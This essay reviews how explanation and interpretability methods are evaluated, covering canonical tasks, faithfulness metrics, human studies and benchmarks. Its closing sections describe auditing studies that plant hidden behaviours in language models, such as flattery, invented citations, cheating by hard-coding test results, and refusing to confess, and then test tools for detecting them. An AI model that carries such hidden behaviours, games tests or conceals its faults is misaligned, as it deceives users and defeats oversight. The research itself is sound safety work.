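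The sample has to be large enough to estimate the errors and λ reliably, because the guarantees hold only approximately in small samples. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) finds no universal minimum, because the number depends on factors such as how much people vary and which subgroup the researcher is studying. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough people to estimate the errors would be just as satisfied using only those people. The method is most useful when each participant is expensive, as radiologists are, but studies with expensive participants also tend to have the fewest.

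A program like CoAX, fitted to other officers, could supply the predictions instead of a language model if it predicted individual answers better. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) offers a way to compare the options by measuring how many human answers an ordinary algorithm must learn from before it predicts new ones as well as the language model does. If that number is small, the bank could train its own predictor on a pilot study.

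A correlation of 0.35 would at best reduce the total for the bank's 110 arms, at 35 people each, from 3,850 participants to about 3,400. With so few people in each arm, the estimates of λ would also be unreliable. Screening out most of the arms first would leave far more people for each remaining arm.

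## Why has interpretability research not agreed on canonical tasks?

The bank's 110 arms share the same files, questions and scoring key, so the bank can compare their results with one another, but comparing them with anyone else's is much harder. Another bank might report that LIME raised its officers' accuracy by 8 points, but it would have used different files, its officers may have had more experience, and it may have asked a different question.

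A canonical task would fix these things for everybody. For the loan model, it could specify:

- the question: would the model approve this applicant after a stated change?
- the materials: the same loan model, 200 files and practice examples
- the population: loan officers with at least a year's experience
- the correct answer: the model's output for the changed file
- the score: the gain in accuracy over a group that sees no explanation

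If papers used the same tasks, their results could accumulate. In Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test, LIME raised accuracy by 5.7 points with a margin of error of 9, so the result doesn't establish whether LIME helped. If five teams ran the same test on new participants, the margin of error for their average would shrink to about 4 points (9 ÷ √5), small enough to establish a gain of that size. An average over five studies of different questions would be hard to interpret.

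*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points out that in much of machine learning, new methods have to show gains on established benchmarks, and that these benchmarks have moved from toy problems to realistic ones. Interpretability researchers face no such pressure. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) calls the field's progress slow and fragmented, and cites a finding that one in three papers evaluated explanations only with anecdotes.

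### A table of tasks and methods

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed building repositories of real problems as shared tasks. These would be like existing collections of datasets, but people would do the assessment. One repository might hold clinical cases in which the doctor has information the model lacks. Another might hold loan decisions that a lawyer has to check for discrimination. Ideally, experts would agree in advance to test new methods on these cases.

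The results would fill a table with a row for each task and a column for each method. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that an algorithm could then find a few hidden factors that explain the pattern, much as a film website predicts ratings from other people's ratings. Suppose the bank has measured these gains in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Task | Short rule | All attributions | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|---|
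| Decide on a file in one minute | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| Check for an illegal feature | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Advise a refused applicant | 11 | 11 | ? |

Two hidden factors fit the first two rows. They could be brevity and detail:

gain = need for brevity × brevity of method + need for detail × detail of method

The short rule has a brevity of 3 and a detail of 1, the full attributions have 1 and 4, and the bar chart has 2 and 3. For deciding in a minute, brevity has a weight of 4 and detail a weight of 1, so the bar chart's gain is 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11. For checking for an illegal feature, only detail matters, with a weight of 3. For the third task, the weights b for brevity and d for detail are unknown, but the short rule and the full attributions each had a measured gain of 11. This gives 3b + d = 11 and b + 4d = 11, so b = 3 and d = 2. The bar chart's predicted gain is then 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, which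 makes it the best choice even though nobody has tried it on this task.

The algorithm would output only the numbers, and a researcher would have to guess that they stand for brevity and detail. The perfect fit proves nothing here, because two factors can reproduce any two rows exactly. A real table would need many more tasks than factors, and the researcher would have to hold back some cells to check the predictions.

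Filling the table would be expensive. Twenty tasks and ten methods make 200 cells, which would require 7,000 people at 35 per cell, and many of them would have to be doctors, lawyers or loan officers. Margins of error like Hase and Bansal's would also be larger than most of the differences in the example.

Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore suggested testing likely factors in cheaper experiments first. Tasks might differ in how much time and expertise the user has, whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model, and which part of the problem is underspecified. Methods might differ in the number and kind of ideas a reader has to take in. On this view, catching a medical error at the bedside could resemble spotting abuse on social media, because both require a quick decision about a single case. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) proposes identifying a task's factors first,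 then designing the explanation algorithm around them.

### Meals for aliens

Doshi-Velez and Kim were both on the team that tried this. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, invented a system that recommends meals to aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Its explanations were lists of if-then rules. If one rule says that a calm alien wants dairy or vegetables, the three kinds of question look like this:

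- Simulation: choose a meal for this calm alien.
- Verification: would milk satisfy it?
- Counterfactual: would your answer about milk change if the alien were no longer calm?

A parallel version replaced the meals with medicines but kept the logic, to see whether higher stakes changed the results. In both versions, the researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of times a condition reappeared, and the number of new concepts the explanation introduced. This made six experiments with 150 crowd workers each. The researchers kept 367 of the 900 workers and excluded the rest, mainly for failing the practice questions.

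New concepts slowed people down most, by about 6 seconds each. An extra rule added about 1 second, but this effect was statistically clear in only one of the two versions. Repeating conditions had no clear effect. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time than when the rules named it once and referred back to it, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people got more of them wrong.

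These results give some support to the idea of shared tasks. Of 21 effects that were clear in at least one version, 19 went in the same direction in both, and broadly the same kinds of complexity slowed people down on all three questions. But the two versions had identical logic, so the results show agreement only between very similar tasks. The experiments also compared only hand-written rule lists. These rules did not explain an actual model, so an unfaithful explanation could never mislead participants. Lage and colleagues left it to later work to connect their questions to real tasks such as finding a model's errors.

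### Explanations have different purposes

Nofshin and colleagues use a loan model to show that one explanation can't be best for both a refused applicant and a compliance officer. The applicant wants to know the one or two changes that matter most, while the officer, who is checking whether the model uses gender, needs to see every feature, however small its influence. If a method drops small attributions to keep the display simple, it helps the applicant, but the officer may miss a breach of the law.

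Explanations have many purposes. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) sorts studies into six contexts, including improving a model, judging what it can do and making a decision with its help. Even within one context, how useful an explanation is depends on what the recipient knows and prefers, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026).

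Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when nobody can completely state what the model should do. If the bank could write down everything it means by a fair decision, it could test the loan model for fairness directly. Their argument suggests a deeper problem for canonical tasks, because a task needs a scoring key, and the key can only cover the part of fairness that someone has written down.

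### The same name for different questions

Different purposes explain why the field has no single canonical task, but they don't explain why researchers who study the same task use different versions of it. Here are three versions of counterfactual simulation, applied to Maria:

| Version | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | What would have to change for the model to approve her? | Several, such as cutting debt payments to 35 percent |
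| Hase and Bansal | Would the model approve her if she earned £50,000? | No, she would score 46 |
| Chen and colleagues | Would her score rise if she earned more? | Yes |

An officer needs only the direction of the effect to answer the last question. The second also requires its size and the distance to the cut-off, and the first requires knowing which features could change and by how much. Lage and colleagues ask another version, whether a recommendation becomes right or stops being right after a change. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the simulated user sees a language model's answer to one question about a text and predicts its answer to another question about the same text.

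Nofshin and colleagues cite as a puzzle that LIME was the best method in Chen and colleagues' counterfactual task, while the prototype method was the best in Hase and Bansal's. These results may not conflict, because Chen and colleagues never tested the prototype method, and in Hase and Bansal's test its gain of 9.5 points (with a margin of 8.6) isn't clearly larger than LIME's gain of 5.3 (with a margin of 10.6). The studies also differed in their data, participants and question, and without a shared task, nobody can say which difference mattered.

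Researchers who ask the same question can still disagree about procedure. Hase and Bansal saw "a serious need for consensus on proper procedure" in forward simulation, partly because three earlier studies had tested people on the same items that the explanations described. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) then criticised Hase and Bansal's own procedure. The students in that study saw the true labels while learning and always did the round without explanations first, so practice may have influenced their later scores. Researchers also disagree about the control group. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that comparing an explanation with no explanation is too weak a test, and looks at evidence on placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information.

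### Faithfulness has several formulas

Nofshin and colleagues cite a survey that found over 100 formulas for desirable properties of explanations, including more than 20 for robustness. With so many formulas, it would be hard for the field to avoid these disputes by agreeing on a property that every explanation should have.

Formulas for the same property can rank explanations differently. One common way to measure faithfulness is to replace the feature that an explanation calls most important with a baseline value and see how far the model's output moves. Suppose a model gives a score of 66 to an applicant, Daniel, who earns £50,000, spends 30 percent of it on debt and has ten years in his job. One explanation names his years in the job as the most important feature, and another names his debt. The choice of baseline values can change which explanation ranks as more faithful.

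| Baseline | Change after removing years in job | Change after removing debt |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 10 points | 0 points |
| Zero | 20 points | 24 points |

The first explanation scores higher when the baseline is the average, and the second scores higher when it is zero. SHAP, as used earlier for Maria, compares each feature with the average, so it would identify Daniel's years in the job and score well on a test that uses the same baseline. Colin and colleagues note this bias as a known criticism of faithfulness measures.

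*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* argues for evaluating explanations only on inputs that resemble real ones, which would rule out some baselines. An applicant with no income would probably be excluded. But the paper also acknowledges that researchers have no reliable true explanation to compare the others with, so they cannot directly check which formula is right.

The same problem affects mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers compare sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct a network's activity and how few patterns they use. Methods for finding circuits (the parts of a network that produce a behaviour) are instead compared by coverage, faithfulness or speed. An improvement on one kind of score can't be compared with an improvement on another. The review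 also leaves open whether a mechanistic explanation has an objectively correct answer.

### When the simple task gives a different result

Any affordable canonical task will probably be simplified, so its results need to carry over to real decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal, and was right three times out of four. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

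In the simple task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, other people made their own judgments about the meals, with advice from the AI. The figures below for the decision task come from the 65 people who also saw explanations.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred in the prediction task | 62% | 38% |
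| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred in the decision task | 37% | 63% |

Accuracy in the prediction task did not favor either explanation, but people caught far more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals. In the decision task, people preferred the other explanation, so choosing by preference would have meant catching fewer mistakes.

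The choice of score matters as much as the choice of question. The AI was right 75 percent of the time, so overall accuracy in the decision task works out to 0.75 × 78 + 0.25 × 63 = 74 percent with similar meals and 73 percent with ingredients. Recording only overall accuracy would have hidden the difference between the two explanations, even in a canonical task that used the real decision.

Buçinca and colleagues think the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it and accept the advice. In a follow-up, 11 people thought aloud during the decision task, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. This fits the theory, because thinking aloud also makes people pay attention, but the group was small and mostly graduate students. The main experiments gave the same results when the researchers repeated them.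 Still, they used one topic and two explanations, so they show that a simple task can mislead, but not how often.

A simulated user probably has more in common with the people doing the prediction task than with a busy loan officer. A classifier receives every number in the display and a language model receives the whole prompt, so neither is likely to skip the explanation for the reasons the loan officer would.

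### The best heat map depends on the task

Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 people to find out whether heat maps help people predict an image classifier. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without explanations. The score for a round is

utility = accuracy after training with heat maps ÷ accuracy after training without them

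In one task, for example, people trained with a method called Grad-CAM were 84.1 percent accurate in the last round, compared with 77.6 in the first. The group without heat maps reached 62.9 percent in the last round, so Grad-CAM's utility for that round was 84.1 ÷ 62.9 = 1.34. The researchers combined the rounds into an overall score for each task:

| Method | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
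|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The classifier in the first task relied on the background, such as snow, instead of the animal. Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad clearly helped people discover this. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients clearly helped with the leaves. None of these methods clearly helped with the foxes, where the classifier often made mistakes. If the field had adopted only the first task, Grad-CAM would have ranked first and Saliency joint last, although Saliency tied for first on the leaves.

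The usual faithfulness score would not have predicted these results. It measures how much the classifier's confidence drops as the pixels ranked most important are removed. Colin and colleagues found that this score was weakly, and possibly negatively, related to utility, and that the least useful methods in the first two tasks were among the most faithful. Six methods per task are too few to establish that faithfulness reduces utility, but the results make it risky to use this score in place of a test with people.

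Heat maps may have failed on the foxes because they show which regions of an image affected the classifier's decision but not which features in those regions mattered. If a map highlights the ears of both species, it doesn't show which feature of the ears distinguishes them. The researchers found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

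Colin and colleagues' procedure comes close to a canonical task. Each participant sees only one method, so another team can test a new method on new people and compare the results with the published scores. Colin and colleagues put the cost at about $50 per method and task. The price is low because the participants are crowd workers who spend 5 to 8 minutes on the test, so the procedure is less suitable for explanations intended for radiologists.

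### Simulated users need tasks too

SimEvals needs a correct answer to each question to train a simulated user. Changing the question from "does the score rise?" to "does the bank approve?" produces a different simulated user, which may do best with a different explanation. Guo and colleagues' perfectly rational reader also depends on the task, because calculating its best answer requires knowing how the task scores answers.

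The lack of canonical tasks also makes it hard to compare simulated users. Researchers have validated them on furniture prices, imaginary aliens, mislabelled photographs and fraud cases. Yang and colleagues' model had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people across photographs, while SimEvals had one of 0.2 across four displays in the fraud study. These correlations can't be compared directly, because the two studies ranked different things and the fraud study had no clear human ranking to match. A fair comparison would give both simulated users the same questions and check their answers against those of the same people.

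Simulation could help in return by filling Doshi-Velez and Kim's table with fewer human experiments. A researcher might simulate all 200 cells and test 30 of them on people. But the simulated user's behavior would affect every simulated cell. If it adds up numbers perfectly, methods that display many numbers will do well on every task, and the algorithm may find a hidden factor that describes the simulated user instead of the people it stands for. To detect this, the researcher would have to spread the 30 human tests over many tasks and methods.

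Publishing a canonical task would also make it easier for later language models to memorise the human results.

### Common tests or specific uses

Several recent papers call for common standards. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that every laboratory state its claims in the same form, listing the parts of the network involved, the intervention and the measured outcome, so that a program can recompute the scores. It also responds to the objection that success at some tasks, such as steering a model "well", is hard to judge objectively. Its guidelines would require tests on realistic benchmarks and mark approaches without such tests as "largely uncertain", but they wouldn't impose an arbitrary threshold for success.

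Common tasks would also stop researchers from choosing tasks that suit their methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that evaluations on tasks that aren't cherry-picked are still relatively uncommon, and that interpretability techniques have not been consistently useful in them. It warns that without such evaluations, the field may favour methods that work only in simple, best-case conditions.

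Other researchers think explanation methods should be tested for specific uses rather than in general. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) compare these methods to medical instruments. An X-ray can reveal a fracture and a heart monitor an irregular rhythm, but neither lets a doctor "understand" a patient's health in general. They want researchers and users to agree on narrow uses, such as finding out whether an image model detects tennis rackets by looking for the people holding them. Two members of that team later reported that, in real applications, explanations did not help people detect fraud or match papers with reviewers (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023, *Are model explanations useful in practice?*).

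Jessica Hullman, one of Guo's co-authors, similarly complains in a blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, that evaluation has turned into testing explanations against every criterion anyone can think of that is unrelated to a task. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) argues for reliable metrics but also presents the objections to universal ones, that hospitals and financial auditors need different things from an explanation and that a single standard could hold back innovation.

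The two sides are closer than they seem, because a narrow use can still have fixed materials, answers and scoring, and a collection of such uses would look much like Doshi-Velez and Kim's table. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) takes a middle position and recommends benchmarks for each domain. It also recommends relying less on human evaluation and more on whether methods give consistent results. This second recommendation is harder to defend after Colin and colleagues' experiment, because methods can agree with one another and still not help anyone.

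A set of tasks for each domain seems the most promising option, because results from human studies so far give little reason to expect one method to work best in every domain. Adopting these tasks would still require many researchers to give up their own designs, and they have little incentive to do so. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, the field doesn't sufficiently reward work that demonstrates practical value.

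Any fixed test, however narrow, also gives people a reason to optimise for it. The closest evidence is that proxy metrics favour methods that share their assumptions, as in Daniel's case. Tests with human participants have some protection because nobody can afford to run thousands of user studies to tune a method, but simulated users remove that protection. A developer could adjust an explanation method until a trained classifier scored 100 percent, and the method might achieve this by giving every approved applicant attributions that end in an even digit, a pattern no loan officer would notice. The organisers of a canonical task could guard against this by keeping some files secret and having people do the final test, but someone would have to pay those people for each new method.

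## Which shared tests exist, and what do they standardise?

Several research groups have published shared tests. Most avoid paying participants to evaluate each new method, either by reusing human judgements collected once or by using data and models built so that the right answer is already known. Two tests still use real participants and standardise the user study.

### The same questions for every explanation

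*HIVE*, by Kim, Meister and colleagues, sets two tasks for testing explanations of image classifiers. In the agreement task, a person sees one output with its explanation and rates how confident they are that the output is right. In the distinction task, the person sees explanations for four possible labels and picks the correct one, so random guessing is right 25 percent of the time. The label names are hidden so people can't answer from their own knowledge of birds.

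The agreement score is the share of outputs that people judge correctly. With Grad-CAM heat maps on bird photographs, people accepted 72.4 percent of the classifier's correct outputs but rejected only 32.8 percent of its wrong ones. In a test with equal numbers of both, the overall score would be (72.4 + 32.8) ÷ 2 = 52.6 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. With the other three methods, people rejected between 37 and 46 percent of the wrong outputs.

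BagNet, a classifier with built-in explanations, makes a heat map for each label, adds up the values in each map and outputs the label with the largest total. People who saw four of these maps for a bird identified BagNet's output only 50.4 percent of the time when BagNet was right and 30 percent when it was wrong. A simulated user like the trained classifiers in SimEvals could learn to add up the values in each map and would then get almost every answer right.

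HIVE standardises the question participants answer but not the interface that presents the explanation. Kim and colleagues designed a separate screen for each method and simplified the complicated explanations. For example, ProtoTree explains an output with up to ten yes-or-no decisions, but participants made only the last two. ProtoTree and BagNet are also classifiers themselves, so comparing them with Grad-CAM means comparing different models as well as different explanations.

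*OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) standardises more of the study. It supplies a web application, seven datasets with trained models, six attribution methods and a script that computes the scores. Each participant reads instructions, passes an attention check, makes 20 decisions and fills in a survey. The study covers one of the five purposes in Kenny and colleagues' benchmark: helping people decide when to rely on a model.

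With only two possible answers, every mistake comes from either following a wrong output (over-reliance) or overruling a right one (under-reliance). For people who saw SHAP attributions for loan applications, these made up 19.8 and 4.4 percent of decisions, which leaves an accuracy of 100 − 19.8 − 4.4 = 75.8 percent. Ma and colleagues tested 371 people on two datasets:

| Display | Loan applicants | Criminal defendants |
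|---|---|---|
| File only | 49.7% | 53.3% |
| File and model output | 62.4% | 54.5% |
| With LIME | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| With SHAP | 75.8% | 57.0% |
| With SmoothGrad | 55.2% | 52.8% |
| With Integrated Gradients | 73.7% | 56.8% |
| Model by itself | 67.5% | 59.5% |

On the loan files, people with SHAP or Integrated Gradients did better than people alone or the model alone. On the defendants, no one did better than the model. Ma and colleagues found that people generally trusted LIME's explanations most, so choosing a method by the survey would have given a different result.

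The published standard errors for the loan result are probably too small. They are about 2 points, which is what 600 independent answers would give (√(0.25 ÷ 600) = 0.02), but each condition had only about 30 people answering 20 questions each, and people differ in ability. People shown SHAP explanations spent an average of 3.7 seconds on each application, hardly enough time to read it. A standard procedure makes such a result easier to repeat, but it doesn't ensure that participants study the explanations.

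### Comparing explanations with human judgements

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) collected their human data in advance. For each of 1,100 images and 400 documents, ten people marked the regions or words that best represented the subject. Regions marked by more people count as more important. A program can then compare a new method's output with the stored marks, so testing the method requires no new participants.

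The score is the average difference between the explanation and the marks. Suppose all ten people mark "dull" in a negative film review, four mark "plot", one marks "film" and nobody marks "the":

| Word | People | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| plot | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| the | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average difference is 0.9 ÷ 4 = 0.225, and a perfect match would score zero. Mohseni and colleagues found these graded marks more effective for evaluating explanations than a plain outline of the object. They also found that people's ratings of explanations were biased, partly by how the explanations looked.

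An explanation scores well on this test if it shows what people consider important, even if the model uses something else. An accurate heat map for the husky classifier in Colin and colleagues' study would highlight the snow in the background, but Mohseni and colleagues trimmed their marks to the outline of the object, so the test would count all of that snow as error. Mohseni and colleagues state that their benchmark doesn't measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

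*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2025) tests how well explanation methods group parts of the input into units that experts would recognise. A surgeon, for example, thinks about organs, so a method has to group the separate pixels that a heat map scores into units that make sense to a surgeon. FIX has six datasets, covering maps of matter in the universe, exploding stars, politeness, emotions, chest X-rays and gallbladder surgery. The two medical datasets score the groups against experts' annotations. The other four use formulas that the researchers developed with experts to rate each group.

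In the medical datasets, a group's score is the number of pixels it shares with the best-matching expert region, divided by the number of pixels in either. Suppose an image has six pixels, and a surgeon assigns pixels 1 to 3 to the liver and 4 to 6 to the gallbladder. A method proposes one group with pixels 1 to 3 and another with pixels 3 to 6. The first group scores 1 and the second scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Each pixel gets the average score of the groups that contain it, so pixel 3 gets 0.875, and the whole image scores

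(1 + 1 + 0.875 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75) ÷ 6 = 0.85

Jin and colleagues found that existing methods matched the experts poorly. A better match would make an explanation easier for surgeons to discuss, but the score doesn't show whether the model uses those organs or whether the explanation helps surgeons make better decisions.

### Hiding the answer in the data

*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses generated images, so it needs no human annotation. In the simplest task, a noisy image contains either a T-shaped block of pixels at the top left or an L-shaped one at the bottom right, and a classifier learns to tell which. Developers upload an explanation method's code, and the platform runs it on hidden test images and adds the score to a leaderboard.

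One of the scores, precision, is the fraction of the explanation's top pixels that belong to the shapes. In an 8 × 8 image, the two shapes cover 8 of the 64 pixels. If 6 of the explanation's top 8 pixels fall on them, precision is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, compared with an average of 8 ÷ 64 = 0.125 for a random ranking. Pixels in either shape count, because the absence of the T is as informative as the presence of the L.

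Clark and colleagues report that popular methods often struggle to beat random baselines, and that some do worse than a simple edge detector. They attribute this to suppressor variables, which don't indicate the right answer themselves but help the model remove noise. For example, background brightness doesn't indicate which shape is present, but a model can use it to correct for the lighting. Explanation methods then mark the background as important, which EXACT counts as a mistake.

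This is debatable, because a model that corrects for brightness does use the background. Clark and colleagues know what determines the right answer in their data, but not exactly what the classifier learned. A developer who wants to know which inputs affect the model could reasonably object if an explanation lost points for reporting one of them. EXACT's stricter standard is more useful for someone who might mistake a highlighted patch of healthy tissue for a sign of disease.

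### Locating a calculation in a language model

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations of a language model's internals by changing the model's internal activity. Its two tracks use fixed models, tasks and altered inputs, along with a private test set, and neither track involves users.

In the first track, a method has to find the circuit that performs a task. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, a program leaves its activity alone and replaces the activity everywhere else with what the model produces for a different sentence. If the circuit does the work, the model should still prefer "Mary":

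faithfulness = (preference with circuit − preference with nothing kept) ÷ (preference of whole model − preference with nothing kept)

Suppose the preference is 5 for the whole model, −3 when the program replaces everything and 3 when it keeps only the circuit. The faithfulness is (3 + 3) ÷ (5 + 3) = 0.75. The program repeats this for circuits of different sizes and averages the distance from 1, so a method whose circuits copy the model perfectly at every size scores 0. Random circuits scored around 0.7. The best methods scored 0.03 or less on the Mary task in all four models, but no better than 0.18 on difficult science questions.

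The second track starts with a hypothesis about how the model works, such as that it adds two numbers by carrying a one. The method must find where the model stores the carry. A program runs the model on 30 + 47, where nothing carries, and copies the activity at that location into a run on 17 + 25. If the location is right, the model should output 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

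The best method in this track learned its features from examples of the expected answers. Sparse autoencoders, which find features without those examples, did no better than the model's raw neurons. A method gets no credit for discovering a different way of adding, because the organisers choose the hypothesis.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition in which four teams entered ten methods. MIB's second circuit score rewards circuits that perform the task strongly. On the Mary task in GPT-2, the best overall method from the original comparison scored 1.85 on this measure, while a new entry that averages four methods scored 2.43. Another team improved results by discarding connections whose effect changed direction between samples of the data.

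Arad and colleagues describe all the entries as comparable to or better than the strongest baselines, but their results include an exception. A method that traces whole paths through the network had a distance of 0.57 on the Mary task in the Qwen model, compared with 0.01 for the best existing method and 0.72 for random circuits. The leaderboard remains open, and many of its cells are empty. The method that averages four others has scores for only three combinations of model and task, so its lead may not hold for larger models.

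### When a prompt works better

Two other benchmarks from 2025 test whether the features that researchers find inside a language model are useful. SAEBench, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, compares more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures. In one measure, which resembles forward simulation, a language model acts as a simulated user by reading a description of a feature and predicting which texts will activate it. Other measures test whether the features separate different concepts or help remove knowledge from the model they were found in.

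The main result is that gains on the usual proxy metrics (accurate reconstruction with few features) didn't reliably lead to gains on the other measures. A nested design called Matryoshka did slightly worse on the usual metrics but much better at separating concepts.

AxBench, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, includes simple baselines from outside interpretability research. One of its tasks is steering, which means making a model bring a concept into its answers. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the original instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 3 ÷ (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5. If the concept is tennis and the instruction asks for a soup recipe, an answer that only repeats the word "tennis" might be rated 2, 0 and 0,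 and so score 0.

Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models better than any of the interpretability methods. On a second task, detecting whether a concept is present, one of the best methods just subtracted the model's average activity without the concept from its average activity with it. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive on either task.

The steering result partly depends on how researchers choose the features. Later in 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov reported two- to threefold improvements when they chose features that strongly affect the output, which made sparse autoencoders competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. But a user who only wants an answer about tennis can still write a prompt, so an interpretability method needs another use, such as revealing a behaviour that nobody knew to ask about.

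### Searching for a planted behaviour

In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a test by training a language model to do whatever it predicted would earn a high score from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. Four teams who didn't know this had to work out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed.

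An auditing game is much closer to a real use of interpretability than finding the circuit that produces "Mary". But four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Bricken and colleagues avoided the second problem later that year by giving the same model to AI agents, which don't remember earlier games.

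Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extend this to 56 models in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour into one model with example conversations and into another with fictional documents that describe it. They then trained separate copies of each model not to confess, using two different methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

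The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and in every condition except the baseline it also gets one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and another language model checks whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. The investigator repeats this 16 times for each of the 56 models, so each tool's score comes from 896 investigations. This is structured like a user study with a control group, with the investigator as the simulated user.

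| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated inputs | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with inputs written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion makes the model continue a text outside the chat format, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling sets the first words of the model's reply. None of these requires access to the model's internals. Text completion raised the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, but only when another language model wrote the inputs.

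Five tools that read or change a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points. A benchmark with only the first kind of model would have made interpretability look more useful than it was on the others.

The overall averages also don't show that some tools complement each other. Petri is a separate program that runs scripted scenarios on the model. With Petri's summaries, the agent discovered in 41 of 64 runs that a model deferred to users, compared with 17 runs without them. But it recognised an excessive concern for animals in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without them.

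### Why good evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues report that a tool can reveal useful evidence without helping the agent, which they call a tool-to-agent gap. To score a tool without the agent, they gave Haiku a fixed set of the tool's outputs and asked for ten guesses. They also told a stronger model the planted behaviour and asked it to judge whether individual outputs pointed to that behaviour.

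The agent's transcripts show that it wasted good evidence. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In one case, the planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent still asked general questions about coding. In another case, Petri's summaries clearly described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

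Other tools misled the agent. Honesty steering is meant to make a model more truthful by changing its internal activity, but the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those. People make similar mistakes. In an earlier study, volunteers dropped a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

The size of the gap is harder to establish, because the two kinds of test differ in more than whether they include an agent. When scoring text completion by itself, Sheshadri and colleagues collected 50 continuations of the word "Dear", whereas the agent had to think of its own openings. The judge that knew the planted behaviour only had to recognise a clue, which is easier than working out what the clue means. The researchers also used these standalone scores to tune the tools on 12 of the 56 models. One of their best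 examples of a sparse autoencoder helping, where the agent went from succeeding in 1 of 16 runs to 8, comes from one of those 12.

Similarly, some of the large gains from generated inputs may come from the agent seeing far more of the model's behaviour. A single call to one of these tools returns up to 100 responses, and these don't count towards the limit on how much the agent can write. The researchers could have tested this by giving the agent 100 ordinary chat replies to generated questions, but none of their 13 conditions did so.

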